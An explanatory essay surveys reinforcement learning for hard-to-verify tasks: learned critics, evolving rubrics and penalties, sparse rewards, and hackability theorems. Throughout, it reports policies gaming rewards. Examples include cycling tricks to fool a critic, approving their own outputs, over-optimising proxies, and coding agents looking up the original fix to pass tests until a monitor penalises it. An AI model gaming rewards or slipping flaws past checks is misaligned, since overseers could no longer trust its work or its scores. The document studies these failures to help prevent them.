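The critic does best to output a tie unless its confidence in one answer is above 55%. Without the tie option, a critic that couldn't distinguish two answers would have to pick one at random, which would make the policy's reward random too.

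The method follows from trying to make the expert answers as probable as possible. If the policy always reached its optimum for the current reward *r*, with a drift penalty of strength β, the reward's parameters should move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla r]\Big)$$

The first term raises the reward for expert answers, and the second lowers it for the policy's current answers. If the policy starts using a trick that experts don't use, the second term lowers the trick's reward. When the policy's answers match the experts', the terms cancel. Every update uses the policy's current answers, which is how the method deals with distribution shift.

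Cai and colleagues tested RARO on the Countdown number game, a collection of mathematics problems called DeepMath, and poetry. For poetry, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged whether a model's poem was better than the original.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems judged better than the original, 7B model |
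|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Rewarding the expert answer's probability | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Exact verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | none exists |

RARO came close to an exact verifier on Countdown but fell well short of one on DeepMath. On poetry, the task most relevant to open-ended work, it did far better than rewarding the probability of the original poem, but no human readers compared the poems. During poetry training, the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated, as did the validation score, although it rose overall. The reported model is the one with the best validation score, so an outside judge presumably helped decide when to stop.

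A critic that learns only from the latest answers can forget tricks the policy used earlier. Cai and colleagues saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic, so they drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of all past answers. When they removed the store, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic ended up declaring ties. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 35.4% on DeepMath without the store, compared with 41.3% with it.

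Another objection is that a critic can often recognise an expert by style alone, so the policy would learn to sound like an expert without reasoning like one. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this problem and responds by counting the policy's attempts as good examples if they reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are attempts that reach a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted, which keep the expert's style. This labelling requires a final answer to compare, so it can't be used for tasks such as writing a poem.

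### Rubrics and penalties that change during training

Rubrics can change during training too. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searched for documents on each question and wrote a starting rubric from them. At each training step, GPT-4.1 read the policy's attempts at a question and the documents it had found, then wrote new criteria. Some rewarded useful information the rubric had missed, and others penalised bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look more precise.

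A fixed rubric can't list every way an answer may go wrong. Adding criteria during training partly solves this problem, because new criteria can cover faults as they appear. To keep the rubric short, the program drops any added criterion on which all the attempts score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. But a wide spread doesn't show that a criterion is valid, because scores would also vary widely if the judge assigned them at random.

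Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of that gain didn't depend on changing the rubrics. In a separate comparison, runs that used only the starting rubrics finished at most two points below runs that changed them, though the gap grew as training continued. Both beat training on random rewards.

The documents also helped. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the average was 55.6 when a model wrote the rubrics from memory and 56.7 when it searched first. Most of the gain remained when a weaker model wrote the new criteria and graded the answers. After 1,000 steps, the gain was 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was built on, and 5.7 with the GPT models. This suggests that much of the useful information came from the documents and from comparing attempts, although GPT-5 had written the examples for the earlier fine-tuning.

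Li and colleagues (2026) argue that changing the criteria is not enough if the scoring method stays the same. If a response contains unsupported statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower its overall score, while a separate penalty would lower it more. In their method, EvoRS, a language model reviews recent rollouts every five steps and proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the way the scores combine. EvoRS tests each proposal by rescoring the same responses. It adopts the one that best corrects the fault without disturbing the rewards for sound responses, or keeps the current system if none helps.

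EvoRS produced the best writing and role-play according to all three judges in the study, ahead of fixed rubrics and DR Tulu's method. It improved on the starting policy by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in role-play. All the methods used the same scoring model, so a stronger judge during training doesn't explain the difference.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Guerreiro, 2026) keeps a learned reward model and adds penalties to it. A language model periodically reads rollouts and writes a penalty for any undesirable behaviour the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training without the penalties kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better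 results.

Without the penalties, some of these behaviours spread to most responses, and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The penalties still helped after Guerreiro had retrained the reward model on the behaviours already found, so one round of retraining was not enough.

### When the policy and the evaluator drift together

Updating the evaluator can also teach it to reward flaws in the policy's replies. Suppose counselling replies increasingly open with the same sympathetic phrase, and the model that writes the penalties doesn't write one for it. If the evaluator learns from these replies, it may start to give higher scores to replies that use the phrase.

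In their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". The two agree with each other, so nothing inside the training loop reveals the problem. Dash and colleagues' self-judging policy, which learned to approve almost everything, is a simple example. RARO can fail in a similar way. When its critic had to answer without reasoning first, it declared a tie every time. The critic then received a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6 whatever the policy wrote, so the policy stopped learning.

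The survey concludes that human preference data "remains a strict prerequisite" for preventing this. As evidence, it cites URPO, a method that trains one model as both policy and evaluator, and reports that URPO's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator.

That result shows that URPO needed outside information, but not that the information had to be human preferences. Cooper used no human preferences during training, and RARO learned about poetry from poems rather than from comparisons between poems. The survey also weakens its own claim by describing adversarial methods, in which the evaluator trains against the policy's latest exploits without needing new human labels at every step. According to its summary, either human preferences or adversarial competition can serve as a safeguard.

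Competition can't fully replace outside information, though. RARO's critic improves because the program checks its choices against a record of which answer came from the expert. If neither answer came from outside, a correct choice would not be evidence of quality.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry about joint drift more directly. Its system edits the code that directs a language model instead of training the model's weights. It develops agents that write scientific papers alongside agents that review them. One reviewer stays frozen for a stretch of the search while challengers compete on a fixed set of papers with known accept or reject decisions. A challenger replaces the frozen reviewer only if it scores better on that set, and the system then deletes the scores the old reviewer gave.

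Under this rule, if every estimate of a reviewer's accuracy is within η of the true value, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the reviewer it replaces. For example, if the estimates are within two percentage points, each replacement can lose at most four points of accuracy. This guarantee applies only to accuracy on the fixed set, not to new kinds of paper.

In the experiments, a reviewer from a comparison system had higher accuracy on the fixed set but accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the machine-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted machine-written and human papers at similar rates and was 80% accurate on the fixed set. It achieved this partly by being strict overall, accepting 32%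 of a set in which half the papers deserved acceptance. Rewarding rejection also makes sense only if the collected papers were bad, which no person had checked.

The writers that developed alongside these reviewers had 38.8% of their papers accepted by a panel of four automated reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the comparison system with a similar amount of search. They still led by 42.0% to 25.7% without the one panel member that came from the new system. On mathematical proofs, the best proof-writing agent scored 4.33 out of 7 against 4.07 for an existing hand-built agent, but that lead disappeared without the new system's own grader.

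### What has to come from outside the loop

Co-training needs information that stays correct even if the policy and the evaluator make the same mistake, and that covers what the policy is writing now. Cooper's checker met both requirements. A fixed set of human labels meets only the first, which is why a reviewer could do well on such a set and still be too lenient with machine-written papers. The language models behind EvoRS and Guerreiro's penalties evaluate current outputs, but they may miss the same errors as the policy, and neither method has a fixed source of truth that would reveal those errors.

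Ye and Benton's experiments with occasional expert grades showed that training doesn't need the outside information at every step. Cheaper evaluators can grade the remaining rollouts if someone regularly checks those evaluators against fresh samples.

The survey is more right about human preferences for some tasks than for others. For a research report, documents can show that a claim is false, whatever anyone prefers. For a story, a critic can learn from expert examples what good work has looked like, but not whether readers would like something new. If quality depends on what readers think, some of them eventually have to read what the policy writes.

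## Long agent tasks whose outcome is rare or late

Even an accurate verdict on finished work is of little use for training if nearly every attempt fails or the verdict arrives too late. This is often a problem for agents, which are language models that work through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or searching a database, and reading the results. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions to repair a program before it has anything worth testing.

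### Sparse rewards, delayed rewards and credit assignment

When successes are rare, most groups of attempts provide no signal. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain any success. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% do. Larger groups help, but by the formula in *Knapsack RL* (2025), a group needs about 230 attempts to have a 90% chance of providing a signal at the 1% success rate, and about 2,300 at 0.1%.

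Training is slow when results arrive long after the actions that produced them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. If each attempt had lasted a day, those steps would have taken 28 years. More machines would allow more attempts per step but wouldn't shorten each one.

Credit assignment means working out which actions caused the result. As Rad and colleagues explain, methods such as GRPO treat the whole output as a single decision. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and ruins its work by deleting a file on the 40th, the update makes all 1,000 less likely. Comparing many attempts can reveal the mistake, but small effects are hard to detect. If one choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, it would take about 40,000 attempts, half of them with that choice, for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the choice raises the chance to 60%, about 400 attempts would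 be enough.

These problems can occur separately. Guessing a password rarely succeeds, but the result is immediate and only one action needs credit. An agent writing a long program may pass the tests on half its attempts, but it can still be unclear which decisions mattered.

### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the policy succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in a result is

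$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula. The table shows what this means for attempts of a million tokens each.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 million |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 million |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 million |

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used this limit to compare reinforcement learning with pre-training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that during most of pre-training, each token provides about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a whole attempt provides at most one bit, whether it is a reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens or an agent's attempt of a million. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000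 to 1,000,000. He suspects that this makes models strong on the tasks they train on, with less improvement elsewhere.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is. Partial credit can raise the limit. A score with six equally likely values carries 2.6 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained score.

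Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computing when answering typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Low information per attempt can't fully explain this, because a constant handicap would increase the computing needed for every improvement by the same factor, without making each further improvement harder to reach. Attempts that grow longer during training could explain part of it, because the information per token then keeps falling.

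In a February 2026 reply, the research organisation Epoch AI agreed that extra computing at the time of answering often looks cheaper for tasks a model can already solve. But it said there was little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and thought the method had probably become more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. It added that more reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that no amount of computing at the time of answering would make possible.

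### Paying for parts of a task

Explorer-Zero, the method of Liu and colleagues, tackles sparse rewards by splitting tasks into parts that a program can check. One model, the proposer, explores a simulated environment, sets itself a task and carries it out. It saves a snapshot of the environment after each part and at the end. A second model, the solver, starts from the same initial state and sees only the task description. If the proposer saved *K* parts and the solver matches *m* of them at any point, the solver's reward is

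$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final state matches} \\ m/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer earns most for tasks that the solver completes half the time, which is also where a pass-or-fail result carries the most information.

Partial credit helps only if failed attempts earn different rewards. Suppose half of them complete no parts of the task, 30% complete one and 20% complete two. The chance that eight failures all earn the same reward is 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or 0.4%. If 95% of failures complete no parts and the rest complete one, that chance is 66%.

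Liu and colleagues tested three versions of the method on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), science tasks (ScienceWorld) and everyday applications (AppWorld). None of the versions used tasks written by people. The table shows how often the solver succeeded.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes tasks without exploring | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Proposer explores and completes its tasks | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
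| The same, with partial credit | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

On AppWorld, the full method came close to the 62.7% that the same model reached by training on human-written tasks. Partial credit helped most on AppWorld's most complex tasks and reduced the share of attempts with no reward from 39% to 22% by the end of training. But the version with partial credit also rewards the proposer for dividing its tasks into parts, so the solver may have improved partly because the tasks were better.

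Explorer-Zero needs an environment whose state a program can compare with a snapshot. Where this isn't possible, a rubric can divide the task into separate items. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks that required tools such as calendars, databases and email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each attempt against a rubric, and the reward was the share of essential items it met, so an attempt that met three of five scored 0.6.

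On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks, the share of attempts that met at least half of the items rose from 15.8% to 31.9%, and the share that met at least three-quarters rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The results don't include the share that met every item, so they don't show whether the model completed more tasks. Dumitru and colleagues argue that a pass-or-fail reward would have given no signal in most batches, but they don't report a run with one. Their employer, Scale AI, has a commercial interest in the result because it sells training data, built the dataset for this experiment and invites enquiries about it at the end of the article.

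Rubrics can also grade failed attempts at coding tasks. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), also at Scale, note in *Agentic Rubrics* that a failed test doesn't show how close a repair came to working. For each problem, they had an agent study the code and write one rubric, and a language model then scored every attempted repair against it. Most failed repairs scored 0.4 to 0.5, and most successful ones 0.85 or more. Some repairs passed the tests but scored below 0.7, and in 54% of those cases the low score reflected a substantive fault, such as a fix that hid a bug's symptom without removing the cause. Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose between finished repairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scores would work as a training reward.

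### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Partial credit can reward work that is useless to the person who asked for it. Suppose a task has five essential parts. One policy always completes four of them and never the fifth. Another completes all five in 80% of attempts and none in the rest. Both earn 0.8 on average, but the first policy never finishes the task.

Explorer-Zero's reward also has this weakness, because a part still counts even if the solver later undoes it. By the formula, a solver that matches every saved part but leaves the environment in the wrong final state gets *K*/*K* = 1, the same reward as for success.

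*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports a similar problem with long coding tasks. It studies four sources of reward for coding agents: tests, a judge that operates web pages, users' reactions, and an evaluator agent. The evaluator agent is used when a model builds a whole program from a written description. It turns the description into a checklist, tests the program and gives it an overall score. One early version mostly tested individual functions, so it could give high scores to programs that were broken as a whole, for example because of import errors.

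The team added end-to-end tests and changed the evaluator's instructions again. With up to four programs to choose from, the evaluator then picked the one that did best on the original project's tests 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. Even more detailed instructions lowered this rate to 59.6%.

The Qwen Team used the evaluator to select examples for fine-tuning, not to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Training on 9,139 selected examples raised a model's score from 11.4 to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random sample of the same size. Training on all 19,050 examples raised the score to 24.8, so the evaluator mainly helped get more from a limited number of examples.

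One way to protect the whole task is to make each reward depend on several things at once. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, and most of its checks also retest earlier steps. When a step asks for faster code, the reward is

$$r = c \times v$$

where *c* is 1 if the code gives correct results and *v* is 1 if it is fast enough. Fast but incorrect code earns nothing. But multiplying the conditions makes rewards sparse again. If an agent meets each condition half the time, independently of the other, only a quarter of its attempts earn a reward.

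### Finding the actions that mattered

Partial credit separates better attempts from worse ones, but GRPO still gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. A developer can judge one action by restarting the task several times from just before it and several times from just after it. If the restarts from before the action succeed 60% of the time and those from after it only 10%, the action was probably a mistake. But eight restarts after each of 1,000 actions would mean running the task to the end 8,000 more times, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls this approach impractical for long agent tasks.

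A learned critic can instead predict the final result from an unfinished attempt, which also addresses the delay. But *Before the Rollout Ends* found that such critics can be sensitive to changes in the policy or in the software that connects it to its tools. Like other learned rewards, they can go out of date during training.

Users' reactions can show roughly where an attempt went wrong. The Qwen Team collected about 125,000 records of engineers working with a coding assistant and had a language model label each user reply. After the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. The team then trained a model to make the approved stretches of work more probable and the rejected ones less probable. It solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the records. Replies locate problems more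 precisely than one verdict on the whole conversation, but each reply still covers everything the assistant did since the user's last message.

The team also penalised particular actions. Tests check only the final code, so an agent could pass by looking up the original fix. A monitor read each attempt's full record and penalised such shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while the share that passed with one fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The overall pass rate therefore fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. These figures rely on the same monitor, so a pass counts as legitimate if the monitor missed its shortcut.

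None of these methods fully solves credit assignment. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that sparse, hard-to-verify rewards make agent training collapse or stall. The Qwen Team lists credit assignment in long tasks as a direction for future work.

### Outcomes that take months or years

It takes years to learn whether a new diet is good for people, and faster computers can't shorten that wait the way they can shorten a coding attempt. Wei uses this example to show that a proposal can be easy to make but slow to verify. Researchers could test many diets at once, but each update to the policy would still have to wait for the results. If a trial takes two years, ten successive updates take 20 years. Using records of past diets avoids the wait, but they provide little evidence about a diet that nobody has tried.

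Simulation gives faster results. *Before the Rollout Ends* describes SIMIA, a system in which a strong language model simulates the real environment, generating both the tools' responses and the rewards. The policy then learns to succeed in the simulation, which is a proxy for succeeding in the real environment. A simulator of ten years on a new diet would need to capture the biology that a trial is meant to reveal. The policy can learn to exploit any errors in the simulator.

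An early indicator is another kind of proxy. Researchers might measure weight loss after three months instead of heart disease after 20 years. Suppose that, among the diets people have tried, those that cause more early weight loss also lead to less heart disease. A policy rewarded for early weight loss could still recommend near-starvation, because the indicator was reliable for ordinary diets and training pushes the policy towards extreme ones.

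This is over-optimisation, and the delay makes it harder to detect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could measure the gold reward throughout training and see where it peaked, but the true outcome of a diet arrives years after that stage of training. Ye and Benton kept their proxy accurate with expert grades of the policy's latest work, but late outcomes would show only how good the policy's recommendations were years ago.

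When late outcomes arrive, developers can check which early indicators predicted them and use better indicators in the next round of training. Until then, they can keep the policy's proposals close to the kinds of diet for which an indicator has proved reliable. This makes the reward safer to use but rules out the most original proposals.

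## Arguments that the limit is one of principle

Cheaper experts, better judges and faster simulators would ease many of the obstacles to training on open-ended work. Some people argue that a limit would remain because a policy can exploit any proxy, some work is harder to check than to produce, or people disagree about what good work is.

### Whether a proxy can be safe against every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make behaviour worse. Let *J*₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and *J*₂(π) the average it earns under another. The two reward functions are hackable if the policies under consideration include a π and a π′ such that

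$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward function and a true reward function are unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their central theorem covers any environment with a finite number of states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set. An open set is roughly a region of policies in which every action's probability can change slightly in any direction. On such a set, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This still holds if the set includes only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

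The condition is stricter than ranking every response correctly. Suppose a policy can write three stories:

| | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The proxy puts the stories in the right order but can still rank a worse policy above a better one, which makes it hackable. A policy that always writes B has an average quality of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.5, while a policy that writes A 55% of the time and C otherwise averages 0.55 on both. With a single prompt, the only useful proxies that are not hackable are the true scores multiplied by a positive number, with or without a constant added.

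Yet training on this proxy could still work. The policy with the highest proxy reward always writes A, which is also the best story. The theorem shows that some pair of policies is ranked wrongly, but it doesn't cover where training starts, which policies it passes through or when it stops. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition arguably too strict. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as their example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find such policies.

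The theorem also can't explain why RLVR works better in mathematics than in writing, because it applies to faulty mathematics checkers too. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction but rejects the equivalent decimal. A policy that always writes the decimal is always right but gets no reward, while a policy that writes the fraction one time in ten and a wrong answer otherwise gets an average reward of 0.1. The checker is therefore hackable, but policies have learned a great deal from checkers like it.

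Strictly speaking, the theorem may not cover real language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, far more than the number of weights in any model. The policies that one network can represent are therefore a very small part of all possible policies and contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets that contain no open set, and only one of them allows a useful unhackable proxy.

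For finite sets of policies, a proxy can provably be unhackable without ranking every policy as the true reward does. Suppose a robot can clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe because cleaning that one room then earns more than cleaning the other two. Omissions are harmless here only if everything left out of the reward matters no more in total than any single item included. The medical rubrics that rewarded headings and disclaimers but rarely penalised false claims would fail this test.

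*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a less demanding standard. It counts a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy as hackable only if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The proxy for the three stories meets this standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that rewards repaired by its own feedback method meet it too. Meeting the standard means only that the proxy's best policy is no worse than the base policy, which does not guarantee good work.

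Measured over-optimisation is better evidence of danger than the theorem, because it shows that training does reach worse policies. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation. Developers already limit it by stopping training early, and the policy can improve a lot before they have to stop.

### When checking is harder than producing

Wei's law favours tasks that are easier to check than to do, but some tasks are harder to check. Anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops running), but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in an instant, but there is no known fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

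These examples compare producing one instance with judging every possible instance, which makes checking look harder than it needs to be. A checker can reject whatever it can't follow. A program without loops or recursion obviously halts, so the checker can accept it and reject anything harder to follow. It can also require evidence. If whoever produced the 2,000-digit number supplies the two primes, a computer can confirm the claim quickly.

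Rejecting unclear work produces false negatives, but in mathematics, policies usually learned to avoid them. A strict checker could similarly train a policy to cite its sources and show its reasoning. However, good work would receive no reward if the policy couldn't demonstrate that the work was good.

Sending back unclear work is less effective against a producer who wants to deceive. A programmer could hide a subtle trick in code that seems obviously safe, and the checker would have no reason to send it back. Training creates similar pressure even without any intention to deceive, because each update reinforces whatever passed the check.

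Checkers could get help from a second model, though. Finding a security hole in a large program may take an expert weeks, but confirming it is usually easy once someone has pointed it out. Developers could therefore train the second model to look for flaws and reward it for each one that a checker confirms. This would catch many more flaws, but it wouldn't show that none remain. People rarely come across flaws they can't confirm, but that isn't very reassuring, because they would probably overlook such flaws.

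Checking is therefore hardest when good work must be free of some flaw. A single input that breaks a program proves it insecure, but proving it secure requires ruling out every such input. The same problem affects medical advice that must contain no dangerous error and plans that must have no serious side effects. A formal proof can sometimes cover every input to a program, but no comparable method exists for a plan whose effects depend on how other people react.

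Originality is another example. A search that finds no earlier version of an idea leaves some doubt about whether it is new, though a single earlier paper can show that it is old. Language models aren't yet dependable judges of originality. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that models explained their verdicts on research ideas much as people did, but their verdicts differed significantly from human ones. The research institute Ai2, in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026), reports that small changes to the evaluation can produce very different verdicts. Better search could reduce the doubt, since the literature is large but finite, and better judges could make the verdicts more reliable.

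This argument mostly does not apply to short stories, because a reader can finish one in ten minutes and a careful reader can see almost everything that makes it good or bad. The difficulty is that two careful readers may see the same things and still disagree about how good the story is.

### Disagreement about what is good

If two editors read the same stories carefully and still prefer different ones, quality may have no single correct value, so no measurement of it could be exact.

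Developers can choose a target that has a correct value, such as the share of a magazine's subscribers who prefer one story to another. A large enough survey can estimate that share to any desired precision. But deciding whose preferences count is a choice about values, and averaging them discards differences between readers. Suppose every reader gives one story 7 out of 10, while half the readers give another story 10 and the other half give it 3. The averages are 7 and 6.5, so training favours the first story, although half the readers prefer the second. Including the kind of reader in the policy's input would avoid this problem.

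Disagreement also matters less when one piece of work is better by everyone's standards. The editors may all prefer a coherent story to an incoherent one, and a policy can learn that preference even if their other disputes remain unsettled. How much people agree probably varies by field. Reviewers of research ideas, for instance, agreed on the best and worst only slightly more often than they would by chance.

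Observed disagreement can also come from hurried or poorly informed judgments. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Both figures hold if, for example, each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250, because each has then accepted 125 papers that the other rejected.

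If the committees had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of decisions. Their verdicts therefore had some information in common, though not much. More time, better-matched reviewers and a chance to discuss the papers would probably remove some of the disagreement. Only the disagreement that remained would support the argument that quality has no exact measure.

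In science, a question may have a correct answer that nobody can learn in time to use for training. The essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* gives several examples. Ancient astronomers rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because it implied that nearby stars should appear to shift position over the year, and nobody measured such a shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. When Copernicus published his Sun-centred model in 1543, it was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one and no simpler. A reward for fitting the observations of the time would have favoured Ptolemy's model.

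The essay also describes how the same reasoning succeeded once and failed once. Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846, almost exactly where he had predicted. Astronomers then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the irregularities in 1915. A judge assessing the two proposals when astronomers made them would have had little reason to score them differently.

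These cases are extreme versions of the delay in a long medical trial, and waiting eventually resolved them. The essay points out that science advanced before the decisive tests came in, guided by judgments that nobody can fully put into words. A reward model could learn from such judgments, but its errors might stay hidden for decades.

### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

These limits would matter little if training on checkable tasks also made models good at tasks that can't be checked. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took roughly this position in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

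Amodei compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of text, and it generalised poorly. Models began to generalise well once their training covered much of the internet. He expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

He was less certain about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. He said he was almost certain that a reliable path to these exists, but that if he had any fundamental doubt, it was about them. His worry is that models could master everything checkable and carry many of those skills over to open-ended work, but still lack some of the abilities it requires. He gave no measurements of the carry-over in that exchange, and he runs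 a company that benefits if he is right.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured carry-over in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts (5,000) in every run, and changed only the source of the prompts and the type of reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic fields, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model that was not given a reference answer.

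| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
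| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Skill carried over from mathematics. Training with a verifier on mathematics alone produced 45% of the best run's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. Part of this gain may be easy to achieve, because a base model has not been trained to answer requests.

The carry-over then stopped. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the mathematics run. Adding mathematics training after chat training lowered the score from 61.2 to 52.2. By contrast, adding chat prompts kept raising the score, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, although the runs with more prompts also trained for more steps.

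The reverse transfer was much stronger. Training on chat prompts with a reward model produced 93% of the verifier's gain on MATH-500 and nearly all its gain on HumanEval. The verifier kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognise correct reasoning. Or much of the gain may have come from bringing out skills the base model already had, as happened when researchers trained Qwen models on random rewards. A run with random rewards could help to separate these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

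Chat training's lead on these two benchmarks is fairly robust. It was just as large with an 8-billion-parameter model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower AlpacaEval scores but ranked the runs in the same order, with 8.9 and 11.4 for the two verifier runs and 21.9 for chat training with the reward model. The lead on Arena-Hard also remained after correcting for length and formatting.

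Still, the experiment is a limited test of Amodei's claim. A reward model trained on people's preferences between chat responses has a natural advantage on benchmarks that measure such preferences. The models were also small, answered in a single turn and did not use a long reasoning mode, whereas Amodei was talking about much larger models trained on a far wider range of tasks. The results do show that the same model, trained in two ways, can reach equal accuracy in mathematics but score 31 points apart on open-ended requests, so success on checkable tasks alone is weak evidence of success elsewhere.

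### Two tests on AI research

If the case against extending RLVR is right, models should do worse on open-ended work than on checkable work. AI research is a useful test because it includes both kinds of work.

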